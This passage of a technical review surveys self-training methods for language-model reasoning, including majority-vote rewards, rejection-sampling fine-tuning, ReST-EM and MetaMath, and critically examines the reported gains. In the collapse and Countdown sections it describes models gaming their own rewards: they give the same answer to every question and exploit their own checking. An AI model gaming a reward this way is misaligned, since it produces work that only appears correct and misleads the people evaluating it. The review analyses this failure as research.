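Voting normally requires short answers that a program can compare. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (Jiao, Guo and colleagues, 2024) extended it to code. The model writes many programs for a problem, a computer runs them on the same inputs, and the most common output for each input becomes the expected one. Programs that match more of these outputs count as better. The paper's best-known result, a rise from 58.3% to 68.6% on MATH, relied on labels from GPT-4o, a stronger model, as well as the model's own votes,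 so it does not measure self-training alone.

### Votes as rewards

Huang and colleagues collected the votes once, before fine-tuning. In *TTRL* (2025), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning and took a new vote at every step. The model wrote 64 solutions to a question, and each solution used for training earned a reward of 1 if it agreed with the majority and 0 otherwise. They trained the model on the test questions themselves, without the answers.

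After training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA. At least part of the gain on MATH500 came from the form of the answers. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter version solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH500 problems and 36.3% of those of medium difficulty, and it used about 2,300 tokens on each easy problem, out of a limit of 3,072. A model that does worse on easier problems is probably failing to finish or to state its answer clearly. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems, using about 620 tokens on each.

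*No Free Lunch* (2025) reports a similar pattern for rewards based on a model's own confidence. These rewards helped base models early in training but did little for instruction-tuned models, which can already lay out an answer. Form cannot easily explain every gain, though. Zuo and colleagues' method raised the AIME 2024 score of DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which had already been trained to reason at length, from 51.7% to 69.2%. The test has only 30 problems, so the model solved about five more.

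The trained models can also beat their own starting vote by a wide margin. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.8% with a vote over 1,024 samples, while the trained model scored 68.1% with single answers. The paper labels the test AIME 2024, but this is probably a mistake, because Zuo and colleagues published the same trained score for the AMC, an easier competition. Either way, training did more than store the original vote. The votes improve as the model does, and practice on one question can help with another.

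Zuo and colleagues add that most rewards can be correct even when the label is wrong. On AIME 2024, the majority answer was right for only 37% of problems at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were correct, because most wrong solutions also disagreed with the wrong majority and so correctly received no reward. This figure makes the rewards look more useful for training than they are. If 10 of 64 solutions share a wrong answer, 6 are right, and the other 48 have scattered wrong answers, then 75% of the rewards are correct, but every rewarded solution is wrong.

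He and colleagues worked out what repeated voting does to a single question. Let p be the probability that a solution ends in the majority answer, and let β be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous model. If training fully optimised the reward in one round, the new probability would be

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

This multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). If that factor is 2, a majority answer that starts at 40% rises to 57%, 73%, 84% and 91% over four rounds, whether it is right or wrong. Real training moves only part of the way each round, but p still approaches 1 as long as the majority answer stays the same.

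Their experiments on single problems fit this account. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 25 MATH500 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confident solutions. In 22 cases the model became more confident in its initial answer, and in only three did its greedy answer change between right and wrong.

Yet sharpening on one problem can help on others. He and colleagues picked 32 problems for which nearly all the majority answers were wrong and trained the model on those answers. Its scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose. The model cannot have learned correct answers from this training, so the gain must have come from more decisive or better-presented solutions to problems it could already partly solve.

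### Collapse

The score often falls if training continues. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model on its own majority answers to about 17,000 competition problems. At first it improved as fast as a comparison model trained with correct answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the performance the comparison model eventually reached. Its accuracy then collapsed while agreement among its solutions rose sharply, because it was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

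A model whose solutions always agree earns the highest possible reward from majority voting. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model trained on votes wrote correct steps and then gave "0" as its final answer. At least in that example, the reasoning was still correct but the accuracy score did not reflect it, which is the reverse of the usual problem with surface form.

Fixed labels remove the incentive to give every question the same answer. If $108 is already recorded as the majority answer to the restaurant question, a model gets no reward for answering 0. When the labels come from the current model's votes, the model can change a label by changing its answers. One version of the method in *Co-rewarding* therefore takes its labels from a separate source that changes more slowly, and it stayed stable on two datasets where training with majority voting collapsed.

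Rewards for confidence fail in other ways. He and colleagues found that rewarding a solution's total probability led to very short solutions, since each extra token lowers the total. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetitive text, because repeated words are easy to predict.

He and colleagues also tried to prevent the collapse by tuning the training settings, but even their most stable settings for voting failed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Taking more samples per question, which strengthens the push toward the majority answer, made training collapse sooner. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples and within 220 with 16, but lasted a full pass through the data with eight or fewer. In runs of 600 steps, training collapsed with 512 or more questions but not with 32 or 128, which helps explain why voting works fairly well on small test sets.

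A model's average score can rise even as it gets worse on many individual problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked each problem while three models trained on their own majority answers. The models could already solve 44.5% of the problems reliably, learned to solve 0.7% they had failed before, and got worse on 21.6%. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model got worse on 53.8% of MATH500 problems, though its average score rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Many of those losses must have been small, or the other problems must have improved a lot.

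For problems that this Llama model ended up getting wrong, the correct answer won the vote about 58% of the time at the start and almost never in the last third of training. Lin and colleagues noticed that the majority answers change often early on and then settle before the test score falls, which a program can detect without knowing any correct answers. Their method trains less on a problem when its votes look unstable or have settled on one answer, and it raised the same model's average over four tests from 24.1% to 29.2%.

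The result also depends on what the model learned before this training. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that Qwen models, which had seen a lot of mathematics, improved on new problems even when their rewards came from their own outputs. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved only after extra pre-training on mathematics and fine-tuning on solutions with explicit reasoning, and the explicit reasoning was essential.

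Extra votes cannot replace that knowledge. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analysed questions with two possible answers. If the model gives the right answer with probability ½ + γ or ½ − γ, the chance that a vote over m samples misses its preferred answer, the one it gives more often, is at most e^(−2mγ²). For γ = 0.1, this limit is 28% with 64 samples and 8% with 128. The limit is the same whether the preferred answer is right or wrong, and the votes alone don't show whether a confident majority is right.

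Checking an answer can provide information that voting does not, especially when checking is easier than solving. He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, using the model's judgments of its own expressions as rewards. The accuracy of these judgments dropped around step 200 as the model began to exploit its own checking, then recovered to above 50%, while the share of correct solutions kept rising.

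## Adding model-written solutions to a human-written training set

In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) made the comparison with seed-only fine-tuning that was missing from the experiments of Zelikman and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues. They used GSM8K's 7,473 training questions and two families of openly available models from Meta, LLaMA and Llama 2.

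### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

Yuan and colleagues call their method rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They first fine-tune the original model on the human-written solutions, which gives the seed-only model. This model writes 100 solutions to each training question at temperature 0.7. A program discards every solution with a wrong final answer or a wrong calculation. If several of the remaining solutions contain the same equations in the same order, it keeps only one. The researchers then fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the human-written solutions and the remaining model-written ones together.

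One training question is how much Weng earned for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour. One solution divides 12 by 60 to get $0.20 a minute and multiplies by 50, while another computes 12 × 50 / 60 in a single line. Both reach $10, and the filtering program keeps both because their equations differ. It even treats 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 3 = 7 as different. Because it checks only the numbers, it also kept a solution stating that Weng earned $0.20 an hour instead of $0.20 a minute.

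The table gives LLaMA-7B's scores on the GSM8K test.

| LLaMA-7B | One answer | Vote over 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting with eight worked examples | 11.0 | 18.1 |
| Seed-only fine-tuning | 35.9 | 48.7 |
| Human-written and own solutions | 41.7 | 52.7 |

The single-answer score rose by 30.7 points in total. Training on the human-written solutions alone accounted for 24.9 of them, and adding the model's own solutions accounted for the other 5.8. If Yuan and colleagues had compared the final model only with prompting, the effect of its own solutions would have looked about five times as large.

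Training on the model's own solutions added 5.8 points, or about 76 test questions. Voting with the seed-only model added more than twice as much and reached 48.7%, which is 7 points above the self-trained model's single answer, but it took 100 samples instead of one. Self-training also raised voting accuracy by 4 points, so the model did more than learn to give its old majority answer at the first attempt.

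### Variety among the added solutions

The gain was similar for the four smaller models and disappeared for the largest one that Yuan and colleagues trained on its own samples.

| Model | Seed-only | With own solutions | Correct samples per 100 | Distinct solutions per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.9 | 41.7 | 53.3 | 5.25 |
| Llama 2-7B | 41.6 | 47.5 | 60.8 | 5.19 |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.0 | 49.1 | 62.5 | 5.26 |
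| Llama 2-13B | 50.0 | 54.8 | 71.6 | 5.29 |
| LLaMA-33B | 54.6 | 54.5 | 88.7 | 2.78 |

The 33-billion-parameter model solved 88.7% of the training questions but only 54.6% of the test questions. Yuan and colleagues conclude that it had overfitted the training set, so its samples mostly repeated the human-written solutions and added little. At temperature 1.0 it wrote 4.77 distinct solutions per question, and the researchers think a better sampling setting might have produced a gain.

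Taking more than 12 samples per question barely helped LLaMA-7B. It scored 35.9% when trained on the human-written set alone, 37.6% with one sample per question added, 39.0% with three, 41.6% with 12 and 41.7% with 100. Between 12 and 100 samples, the number of distinct solutions per question rose from 2.20 to 5.25, so variety cannot be the whole explanation for the gains, at least for this model. Another limit is that new solutions don't bring new questions. Halving the human-written set had lowered LLaMA-7B's score by 5.0 points, so adding about 40,000 solutions to the same questions helped roughly as much as doubling the human-written set once.

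Yuan and colleagues then pooled the solutions of the four smaller models, which gave about 13 distinct solutions per question. LLaMA-7B trained on the pool scored 49.3% with one answer and 61.8% with a vote over several. Three of the four models were stronger than LLaMA-7B, so this is pipeline-generated data rather than self-training, and the improvement may come from better solutions as well as more varied ones.

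The pool also helped the 33-billion-parameter model, which rose to 56.5%, and to 57.9% when the pool included its own solutions. But its score with a vote over 100 samples fell from 72.6% to 71.3%. This suggests that the training improved selection among answers the model could already produce. LLaMA-65B gained nothing from the pool of smaller models' solutions, scoring 59.0% with them and 59.3% without. The human-written solutions had also improved only its single-answer score, from 50.9% to 59.3%, while its voted score stayed at 69.7%.

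### Leaving out the human solutions

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, trained Google's PaLM 2 models only on the models' own solutions to problems from MATH and introductory problems from APPS, a programming dataset. Their method, ReST-EM, follows the Self-Taught Reasoner's loop, but the model writes 32 solutions to each MATH problem or 64 programs for each APPS problem instead of one. They kept up to ten solutions per problem that reached the right answer or passed the tests, so that easy problems would not dominate. They left out the Self-Taught Reasoner's hints because, in early trials, hints produced many more solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning.

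EM stands for expectation-maximisation, which raises a quantity by raising a lower bound on it. J is again the chance that the model solves a question x, and p(s|x) and R(s) also keep their earlier meanings. For any distribution q that covers only correct solutions,

log J ≥ −KL(q‖p), where KL(q‖p) = Σ q(s) log(q(s) / p(s|x)).

KL(q‖p) is zero when the model's distribution p matches q, and it grows as the two move apart. The two sides of the inequality are equal when q(s) = p(s|x)R(s)/J, which is the model's distribution with the wrong solutions removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. Samples that pass an answer filter come from this distribution. Fine-tuning on them brings p closer to q, which raises the bound. With unlimited samples and perfect training, a round could therefore never lower the average of log J over the training questions.

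The argument does not cover new questions. In the experiments, accuracy on the training problems rose steadily with each round, but most of the gain on the MATH test came in the first round, and the second round lowered the APPS test score. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has 2,342 training problems and MATH has 7,500.

On MATH, the method added 5.94 points to the small PaLM 2 and 6.34 to the large one. On APPS, it added 5.6 and 6.4. The gain did not shrink with model size, whereas it did in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason is that the model that wrote the first round of solutions had not yet trained on the problems, so it had no memorised human-written solutions to repeat. Another possible reason is that MATH and APPS are harder than GSM8K.

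Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a large model on about 5,000 MATH questions that it had solved at least once, using either one human-written solution per question or one of its own, chosen at random. Its own solutions gave the higher test score. They suspect that a model learns more easily from text close to what it would write itself. Three rounds of training on several of its own solutions per question raised the score further. A smaller model, however, learned more from the large model's solutions than from its own.

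Much of the gain on MATH again looks like selection among answers the model could already produce. The large model scored 41.9% after three rounds, while a vote over 64 samples from the untrained model scored 44.0%. Training raised pass@k at every k tested, but usually most at k = 1, and it helped most on problems that the untrained model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Yet training also raised the voted score, to 48.8%, so it changed the most common answer on some problems.

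The evidence that repeating the rounds helps is weak. One round with three times as many solutions scored 40.3%, compared with 41.0% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. With 5,000 test problems, each score has a sampling error of about 0.7 points. In another experiment, training on 4,000 questions gave a slightly lower score than training on 2,000. Singh and colleagues interpreted this as random variation between training runs, which they lacked the resources to measure.

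In transfer tests, training on MATH raised the GSM8K score, and the first round on APPS raised the score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Each round started from the original model. Continuing from the previous round's model instead gave a similar APPS score but much lower HumanEval scores.

Performance did not drop much on any of the 23 varied reasoning tasks in Big-Bench Hard. The MATH-trained model beat the original when both wrote out their steps, but not when they gave only the answer. The researchers also marked the large model's work on a Hungarian school-leaving mathematics exam by hand, using the examiners' marking scheme. Of the models compared, only GPT-4 did better. Hand marking reduces the risk that layout explains the score, but a ranking against other developers' models is weak evidence of how much the training added.

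### Rewriting the questions

Since new solutions to old questions soon stop helping, a natural next step is to add new questions. Yuan and colleagues tried this with LLaMA-7B by having a model write questions to fit its wrong solutions. In one GSM8K problem, for example, a house's value rises by 150%, but the model calculated with 15%, so its solution would be right for a different question. Training on the new questions and their solutions together with the human-written data gave a lower score than training on the human-written data alone. Some of the solutions had other errors, and some of the new questions didn't match their solutions.

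Training on solutions from a stronger model worked much better. *MetaMath* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to write new solutions to the GSM8K questions, rephrase the questions, and reverse them. In one original question, James buys 5 packs of beef at 4 pounds each and $5.50 a pound, and the task is to find how much he pays. In the reversed version, he pays $110 and the task is to find how many packs he bought. Removing solutions that did not reach the known answer also removed many rephrased questions whose meaning had changed.

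Both papers report results for Llama 2-7B on GSM8K, so their training sets can be compared. The last two rows come from Yu and colleagues.

| Training data for Llama 2-7B | Training texts | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompting) | 0 | 14.6 |
| Human-written solutions | 7,473 | 41.6 |
| Plus its own solutions | about 47,000 | 47.5 |
| Plus solutions pooled from four LLaMA models | about 104,000 | 50.3 |
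| GPT-3.5-Turbo's solutions to the original questions | 80,000 | 59.6 |
| Plus rephrased and turned-around questions | 240,000 | 64.4 |

Most of the improvement over seed-only fine-tuning came from having a better writer of solutions, and rewriting the questions added 4.8 points. The number of training examples matters less than the table suggests. Llama 2-7B scored 52.2% when trained on only 7,473 of GPT-3.5-Turbo's correct solutions, the same number as in the human-written set. Training on 7,473 GPT-3.5-Turbo solutions with wrong final answers gave 43.6%, about the same as training on the human-written ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that many of the steps in those solutions were still right. For example, one solution correctly works out that last year's winner ate 21 hamburgers but misses that beating him takes 22.

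Yu and colleagues also tested whether the new questions helped only because they added more texts. Adding 20,000 more solutions to the 80,000 raised the score by 0.1 points. The same number of rephrased questions raised it by 0.4, and the two kinds of turned-around questions raised it by 2.3 and 2.6. The largest gain is only about 34 test questions. Mixing Yuan and colleagues' 47,000 texts into the MetaMath set lowered the score, so more data can also hurt.

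When the questions came from MATH instead, the full pipeline raised Llama 2-7B's GSM8K score to 34.6%. Fine-tuning on MATH's human-written solutions gave only 13.8%, slightly below prompting. The model therefore learned something that carried over to easier problems from the pipeline's solutions but not from the human-written ones. In the other direction, training on GSM8K questions raised the MATH score only from 3.0% to 5.7%.

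Training on model-written solutions can also lower scores on subjects they don't cover. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a stronger model's correct solutions to 15,000 problems from GSM8K, MATH and old AIME papers. Its GSM8K score rose from 51.0% with prompting to 72.3%, but its score on TheoremQA, which asks university-level questions about theorems, fell from 19.8% to 14.9%. Training on 100,000 problems from a wider range of sources raised the TheoremQA score to 22.6%. The study has no baseline trained only on the seed data.

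### How much scores vary between runs

Most of these gains are between 2 and 6 points, and repeating a training run with a different random seed can change the score by as much. Yue and Qu (2026) measured this in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, using geometry problems with the facts from each diagram written out as text. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on its own correct solutions and tested it on 386 easier problems. The model scored 51.8% before fine-tuning, then 60.1% with one seed and 55.7% with another, a gain of about 8 or 4 points. On 184 hard problems, a version trained on a selected mixture of solutions scored 42.9% and 37.0% with two different seeds.

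In a related experiment, which mixed a stronger model's solutions with problems that the Qwen model already solved, one recipe scored between 50.3% and 55.4% depending on the seed. A single run could therefore have shown anything from a small loss to a gain of nearly 4 points.

Testing also adds noise. Even with greedy decoding, the same trained model's score varied by about 3 points depending on which questions the computer processed together. Grouping the questions differently changes the rounding errors in the calculations, which can change a token and lead to a different solution. A larger test set reduces sampling error but not the variation between training runs. Some of the smaller differences above, such as the 0.7 points between one large round and two ordinary ones on MATH, may therefore be due to chance.

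Averaged over several seeds, a version trained on a deliberately varied selection of its own solutions scored 57.3% on the easier problems, 5.5 points above the untrained model. Its pass@16, the share of problems solved by at least one of 16 samples, rose only from 89.9% to 90.4%. Nearly all the gain therefore came from giving correct answers more often on problems the model could already sometimes solve. A vote over 16 samples from the untrained model did better, at 61.1%.

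The nearest equivalent to seed-only fine-tuning in this study was training on texts based on the dataset's proofs in formal notation. This lowered the model's score on the easier problems from 51.8% to 42.5%. It also shortened the model's typical answer from 1,239 characters to 361, leaving little room for the calculations that many of the problems need. Training on the model's own solutions worked much better than this baseline, but mainly because the formal proofs were such poor training material.

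Yue and Qu also checked the reasoning on a harder set of problems, most of which a specialised geometry solver had failed to solve. They had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, check one solution with the right final number for each of 195 problems. It judged only 12 of the 195 derivations to be supported by the given facts. Common faults were relations that the problem never states, such as two lines assumed to be parallel, and theorems used without their conditions. About 12% of the rejections concerned details of the diagram that the text leaves open, so the judge may have been too strict there, but human reviewers agreed with it on all 20 verdicts they checked. On problems this hard, filtering solutions by their final answer would keep mostly faulty reasoning.

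### No gain over the seed-only model

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation*, found that adding a model's own solutions did not improve on seed-only fine-tuning in one task. The model sees codes for the videos a person has watched and for 30 candidates, writes out its reasoning, and ranks ten of the candidates. Only one candidate counts as correct, a video the person went on to engage with. The score is 1 if the model ranks it first, 0.63 if second, and 0 if it is below fifth place.

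The seed solutions in this study were written by Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, not by people. The model, which was shown the correct video, wrote about 11,000 of them. The researchers trained two models on these solutions. They then sampled eight responses per question from each model, kept at most one that ranked the correct video first, and continued training on the kept responses.

| Average score over 400 people | 1.7 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
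|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Before training | 0.114 | 0.168 |
| Seed-only fine-tuning | 0.225 | 0.237 |
| After training on its own solutions | 0.223 | 0.211 |

Self-training did not change the smaller model's performance and made the larger model's worse by 0.005 to 0.047 (95% confidence interval). Even the large gain from the seed solutions came partly from improvements in form. Before training, the smaller model copied the order in which the candidates appeared for 42% of people, and the larger one repeated itself endlessly for 37%. Seed-only fine-tuning eliminated both faults, so self-training had neither left to correct.

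Yuan and colleagues kept several distinct solutions per question and trained the original model again on the human-written and model-written solutions together, while Tang and colleagues kept one response per question and trained further on those responses alone. Both differences probably matter. The filter is also weaker for ranking videos. A random ranking of 30 videos puts the correct one first about once in 30 tries, so at least one of eight random rankings would pass for roughly a quarter of the questions. Wrong reasoning rarely reaches the exact answer to a GSM8K problem by luck, but many of the kept responses in the video task may have been lucky guesses with a plausible explanation attached.

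## What repeated self-training does to variety, calibration and harder problems

Most of the gains so far came from one to three rounds of training on a model's own solutions. Wu and colleagues trained for more rounds and checked what changed besides the score. They found that the model answers more questions correctly at the first attempt, but its solutions become less varied and it does worse on harder problems outside its training set. They call this pattern self-improvement reversal.

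### Three loops and their gains

Wu and colleagues tested three training loops on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using four datasets: CommonsenseQA, GSM8K, MATH and MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. Every loop starts with a round of seed-only fine-tuning. In each later round, the current model writes 50 solutions to every training question and a program marks them right or wrong. The first loop then fine-tunes the model on the right solutions. The second uses preference training, which takes a right and a wrong solution to the same question and makes the right one more probable relative to the wrong one. The third alternates between these two methods.

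The table gives the percentage of test problems solved after seed-only fine-tuning, then in the best later round of any loop.

| | Llama 2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 65.4 → 74.1 | 73.4 → 79.9 | 75.4 → 80.5 |
| GSM8K | 41.6 → 53.9 | 61.8 → 72.8 | 66.4 → 73.3 |
| MATH | 5.9 → 8.1 | 11.6 → 17.6 | 15.3 → 18.7 |
| MBPP | 19.0 → 23.6 | 35.2 → 37.0 | 44.2 → 46.4 |

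Yuan and colleagues raised Llama 2-7B's GSM8K score to 47.5% with one round of training on its own solutions. From the same starting score, repeated fine-tuning on correct solutions raised it to 53.9%, so the extra rounds helped. Most scores levelled off or dipped after four or five rounds. The results in the table are slightly inflated because the best round and the best loop were picked by their test scores.

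### The newly solved problems

Wu and colleagues ran their more detailed tests on Mistral-7B. When given up to 64 samples per problem, the first-round model solved nearly all the problems that later rounds had newly solved. They concluded that the later rounds had mostly made the model better at selecting among answers it could already produce.

On CommonsenseQA, this result is almost no evidence, because random guessing would get all 64 answers wrong on fewer than one question in a million. It is better evidence on GSM8K, but a model with a 5% chance per sample would still get at least one right answer in 64 tries 96% of the time. The finding is therefore compatible with training that raised a model's per-sample chance of solving a problem from 5% to 90%.

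The choice of problems also biases the test towards finding selection. If a model solves a problem half the time, its greedy answer is about as likely to be wrong as right. A copy of the first-round model trained with another random seed would solve some problems that the original missed, and the original would solve most of those within 64 tries. A more informative test would take the problems that the first-round model failed in all 64 tries and count how many the later models solved.

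A GSM8K problem from the paper illustrates selection. A 300-gram bag of chips holds five servings of 250 calories, so someone with 200 calories left for the day can eat 48 grams. In the early rounds, Mistral's greedy answer was 1,050 grams, because it subtracted 200 from the bag's 1,250 calories and labeled the result as grams. Its samples from those rounds already included 48, along with 120, 240 and 420. Later, 48 became the greedy answer.

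### Less varied solutions

Wu and colleagues drew 50 solutions per problem after each round and measured their variety in three ways: the share of word sequences that do not repeat, how much the solutions differ in meaning according to a separate language model, and the share of equations that are unique. All three measures fell in every loop, for both right and wrong solutions. Preference training preserved slightly more variety in meaning than fine-tuning did.

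When a model's solutions look alike, someone who wants one correct answer loses nothing. But the next round of training has less to learn from, and voting, which needs differing answers, becomes less useful. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) calls this loss of variety selection-induced diversity collapse. When the training signal keeps coming from a model's own outputs, the pool of candidate solutions shrinks and correct alternatives to the current majority answer become harder to recover.

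Part of the loss of variety comes from ordinary training settings. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for five rounds on its own unchecked answers to 3,000 trivia questions. The model's entropy on its own answers fell by 60% over four rounds, even though a model should have nothing to learn from its own unaltered samples.

Sumit and colleagues traced the fall in entropy to two settings: sampling only from the top 95% of token probability, and training twice on each answer. Training twice caused most of the fall. When they removed both settings, entropy stayed flat, although they tried this with only one random seed. Wu and colleagues used the same 95% cut-off, sampled at a temperature of 0.75 and fine-tuned for three passes over each training set, so these settings probably account for some of the variety they lost.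 They also measured variety at a fixed temperature. Huang and colleagues found that majority voting over a self-trained model's answers needs a higher temperature to work well, so raising the temperature would probably have recovered some of the variety.

### From school arithmetic to competition algebra

For the transfer test, Wu and colleagues trained models on GSM8K and gave them the algebra problems in MATH, which come in five levels of difficulty. The two loops that include fine-tuning on right solutions lost accuracy as the rounds went on, while preference training alone gained. To see where the gain fell, they computed

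group disparity = (accuracy on level 1 − accuracy on level 5) / accuracy on level 1.

A model that solves 40% of level 1 problems and 10% of level 5 problems has a disparity of 0.75. The disparity grew in all three loops, and Wu and colleagues conclude that preference training improved performance on easy problems at the expense of hard ones. A growing disparity doesn't establish that, because it can also grow when a model improves at both levels. If the model in the example improved to 50% on level 1 and 12% on level 5, its disparity would rise to 0.76.

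The falling accuracy in the other two loops is a clearer loss, but it may depend on the choice to continue each round from the previous round's weights. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, continuing this way gave much worse transfer than restarting from the original model.

Wu and colleagues also found an exception. Llama 2-70B improved on MATH after training on GSM8K with the alternating loop, even though its solutions became less varied and most of the GSM8K problems it newly solved were again ones it could already solve in some samples. They suspect that transfer emerges in larger models. But they trained this model differently, adjusting only a small set of added weights, which may also have limited how far it drifted from the original model.

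Repeated self-training probably produces uneven gains partly because most of the training data comes from easy problems. *Better, Faster* (2026) reports this imbalance in models with long written reasoning. Its remedy includes a sampling procedure that collects more correct solutions to difficult questions.

### Checking the steps as well as the answers

Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, found that training on GSM8K alone can help on MATH if the filter is stricter. The model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, has 4 billion parameters and reasons at length before answering. In each of five rounds, it wrote eight solutions per question, and a program selected which to keep.

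The strictest filter applies four checks. The final answer must be correct. At least 80% of the calculations the program can read must be correct when a computer-algebra library recomputes them. A named quantity must not change by more than half between mentions more than two steps apart. Counts must be non-negative whole numbers. A solution that states 9 × 5 = 50 and then ends with the right answer, 45, passes a filter that checks only the final answer, but it fails the arithmetic check unless at least four other calculations are correct. In the first round, the checks rejected 34% of the 46,836 solutions with right answers.

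The table gives the results after five rounds. The last column shows how much the wording of different solutions to the same problem overlaps, from 0 to 1. This overlap was 0.30 to 0.32 for every filter after the first round.

| Solutions kept | GSM8K | MATH500 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.5 | 45.5 | – |
| One per question, unchecked | 73.2 | 41.4 | 0.64 |
| Majority answer | 85.1 | 48.0 | 0.40 |
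| Right answer | 85.8 | 46.2 | 0.41 |
| Right answer and sound steps | 91.0 | 51.2 | 0.35 |

With the ordinary answer filter, the MATH500 score barely changed, whereas Wu and colleagues saw a loss. With the step checks it rose by 5.7 points, or about 28 problems. This is moderate evidence of a gain, because each score has a sampling error of about 2 points and Zhang doesn't report how much scores varied between training runs. That variation reached about 4 points in Yue and Qu's experiments. The majority filter also did better on MATH500 than the answer filter, although it lets in wrong solutions. If flawed solutions limited transfer, it should have done no better, so at least one of these differences is probably noise.

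Some of the gain may come from learning to finish within the token limit. The model had at most 2,048 tokens per test answer, which is tight for a model that reasons at length, and the training solutions had to fit within 1,536. The answer filter could also teach the model to finish, but the step checks may strengthen the effect. They probably favour short, direct solutions, because a named quantity has more chances to change in a long solution with false starts. Training on solutions with right answers and the same lengths, but without the step checks, would show how much the checks contribute.

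The checks are also rough. About 22% of the right-answer solutions in the first round contained no calculation that the program could read, so they passed the arithmetic check automatically. Zhang also tried preference training on pairs that ranked a sound solution above one that reached the right answer but failed the checks. The model then favoured the sound solution in 63% of pairs, up from 46%, but its GSM8K score was only 0.2 points higher than that of the version fine-tuned on checked solutions.

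### Puzzles larger than any in training

MATH differs from GSM8K in content as well as difficulty. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) varied difficulty alone by using puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The solver must work out who is which from their statements, and each extra person doubles the number of possibilities.

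Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model was trained on puzzles with two or three people, without being given the answers. It judged each of its solutions several times, then was trained to prefer those it had mostly judged right over those it had mostly judged wrong. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved, by number of people.

| Gemma 3 4B | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
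|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.0 | 31.0 | 10.3 | 31.0 |
| One round, own judgments | 70.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 40.7 |
| Three rounds, own judgments | 75.2 | 49.6 | 19.7 | 44.1 |
| One round, true answers | 78.4 | 52.6 | 21.4 | 46.6 |

Accuracy on the largest puzzles nearly doubled, though the model had never trained on them and random guessing solves only about 1% of them. Whether the gap between the smallest and largest puzzles narrowed depends on the measure. After three rounds, the disparity fell from 0.83 to 0.74 by Wu and colleagues' formula, but the plain difference in accuracy grew from 52 to 56 percentage points.

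Pass@32 hardly changed, so the model was mostly giving right answers more often on puzzles it could already solve in some attempts. Relying on its own judgment of its solutions also limited its gains. When Qi and colleagues used the true answers instead in the third round, the overall score reached 52.6%. The gap was smaller for a 12-billion-parameter model that criticised and then revised its solutions, which scored 52.8% against 53.6% for one round with true answers. A 1-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing from any version of its own judgments.

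### Confidence

Self-training can also make a model overconfident in its answers. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tested six models before and after three rounds of training on their own correct solutions to MATH problems, as in the Self-Taught Reasoner but without hints. After each solution, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "yes" as its confidence. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

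| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 3.3 | 3.5 | 0.841 | 0.838 |
| Llama 3 3B | 7.6 | 7.4 | 0.376 | 0.382 |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.3 | 13.5 | 0.496 | 0.494 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 41.4 | 38.2 | 0.101 | 0.124 |
| Qwen3 4B | 40.7 | 43.2 | 0.093 | 0.273 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.9 | 49.5 | 0.196 | 0.179 |

Only one of the six models in Yeom and colleagues' study shows a large loss of calibration, although the study describes the damage as consistent. Even in that model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, the chance that a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one rose from 67.6% to 76.5%. Its calibration error on GSM8K, which was not part of its training, fell from 0.364 to 0.099.

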